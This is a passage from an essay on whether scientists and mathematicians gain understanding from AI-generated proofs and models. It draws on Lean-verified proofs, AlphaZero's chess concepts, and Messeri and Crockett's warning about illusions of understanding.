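The mathematical cases give some support to Räz and Beisbart. Lean removes nearly all doubt about whether a proof establishes its stated theorem, yet the physicist Vishnu Jejjala says that the Yang–Mills proof offered certainty without clarity. The comparison isn't exact, since Sullivan was writing about models of the natural world. Anyone can also inspect any line of a Lean proof, but there are too many for a person to see how they fit together. More time and better summaries can fix that, whereas nobody knows how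 to summarise everything a large network does.

The chess study suggests how the two views might be combined. Schut and colleagues isolated a few of AlphaZero's concepts without having to explain the whole system. They then found positions that displayed those concepts and left the grandmasters to connect the positions with what they already knew about chess.

In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They described three illusions. When a model predicts a phenomenon well, scientists may overestimate how deeply they understand it, much as people overestimate their understanding of how zips work. They may believe they are exploring every worthwhile hypothesis when they are exploring only those they can test with AI. And they may assume that AI is neutral, although it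 reflects the views of its designers and those in its training data.

So far the experts on these proofs have shown little sign of the first illusion. The Yang–Mills committee said it didn't fully understand the proof, and Aaronson expects that understanding some of the new solutions may take years. But these are a few careful people discussing results that everyone knows are new. Scientists who use a model every day for routine predictions might be less aware of what they don't know.

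The worry about unexplored questions is harder to dismiss. If researchers concentrate on questions that AI can settle, they may neglect choosing principles and forming new conjectures. Jejjala points out that in the Yang–Mills case the theory was known, a strategy existed and a computer could check the answer line by line. In quantum gravity, physicists haven't agreed on what to prove. Professional Go players became more inventive after AlphaGo, which is some evidence against the worry. But they were inventing moves within an existing game, while mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking.

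Experts in these cases didn't need to settle whether the machine understood anything. Sometimes they accepted its result as fact. Aaronson reports that OpenAI's models proved that the time needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^(9/4). Many of his colleagues had been confident that the exponent was 2. He now assumes that any proof released by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise. He trusts these proofs because of a track record, as people trust an instrument, and so he can know the exponent without knowing why it is 9/4.

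Experts who came to understand something did more than accept what the machine told them, so they could gain understanding even under the counter-closure principle about understanding, which covers only people who rely solely on what they are told. Grandmasters calculated variations, and Khanna and his colleagues rebuilt an argument. Whether the source understands matters more when experts ask it for help with that work. If a mathematician asks Claude why a step is true, Lean can confirm that the step is valid, but not that the intuition Claude offers is what makes the proof work.
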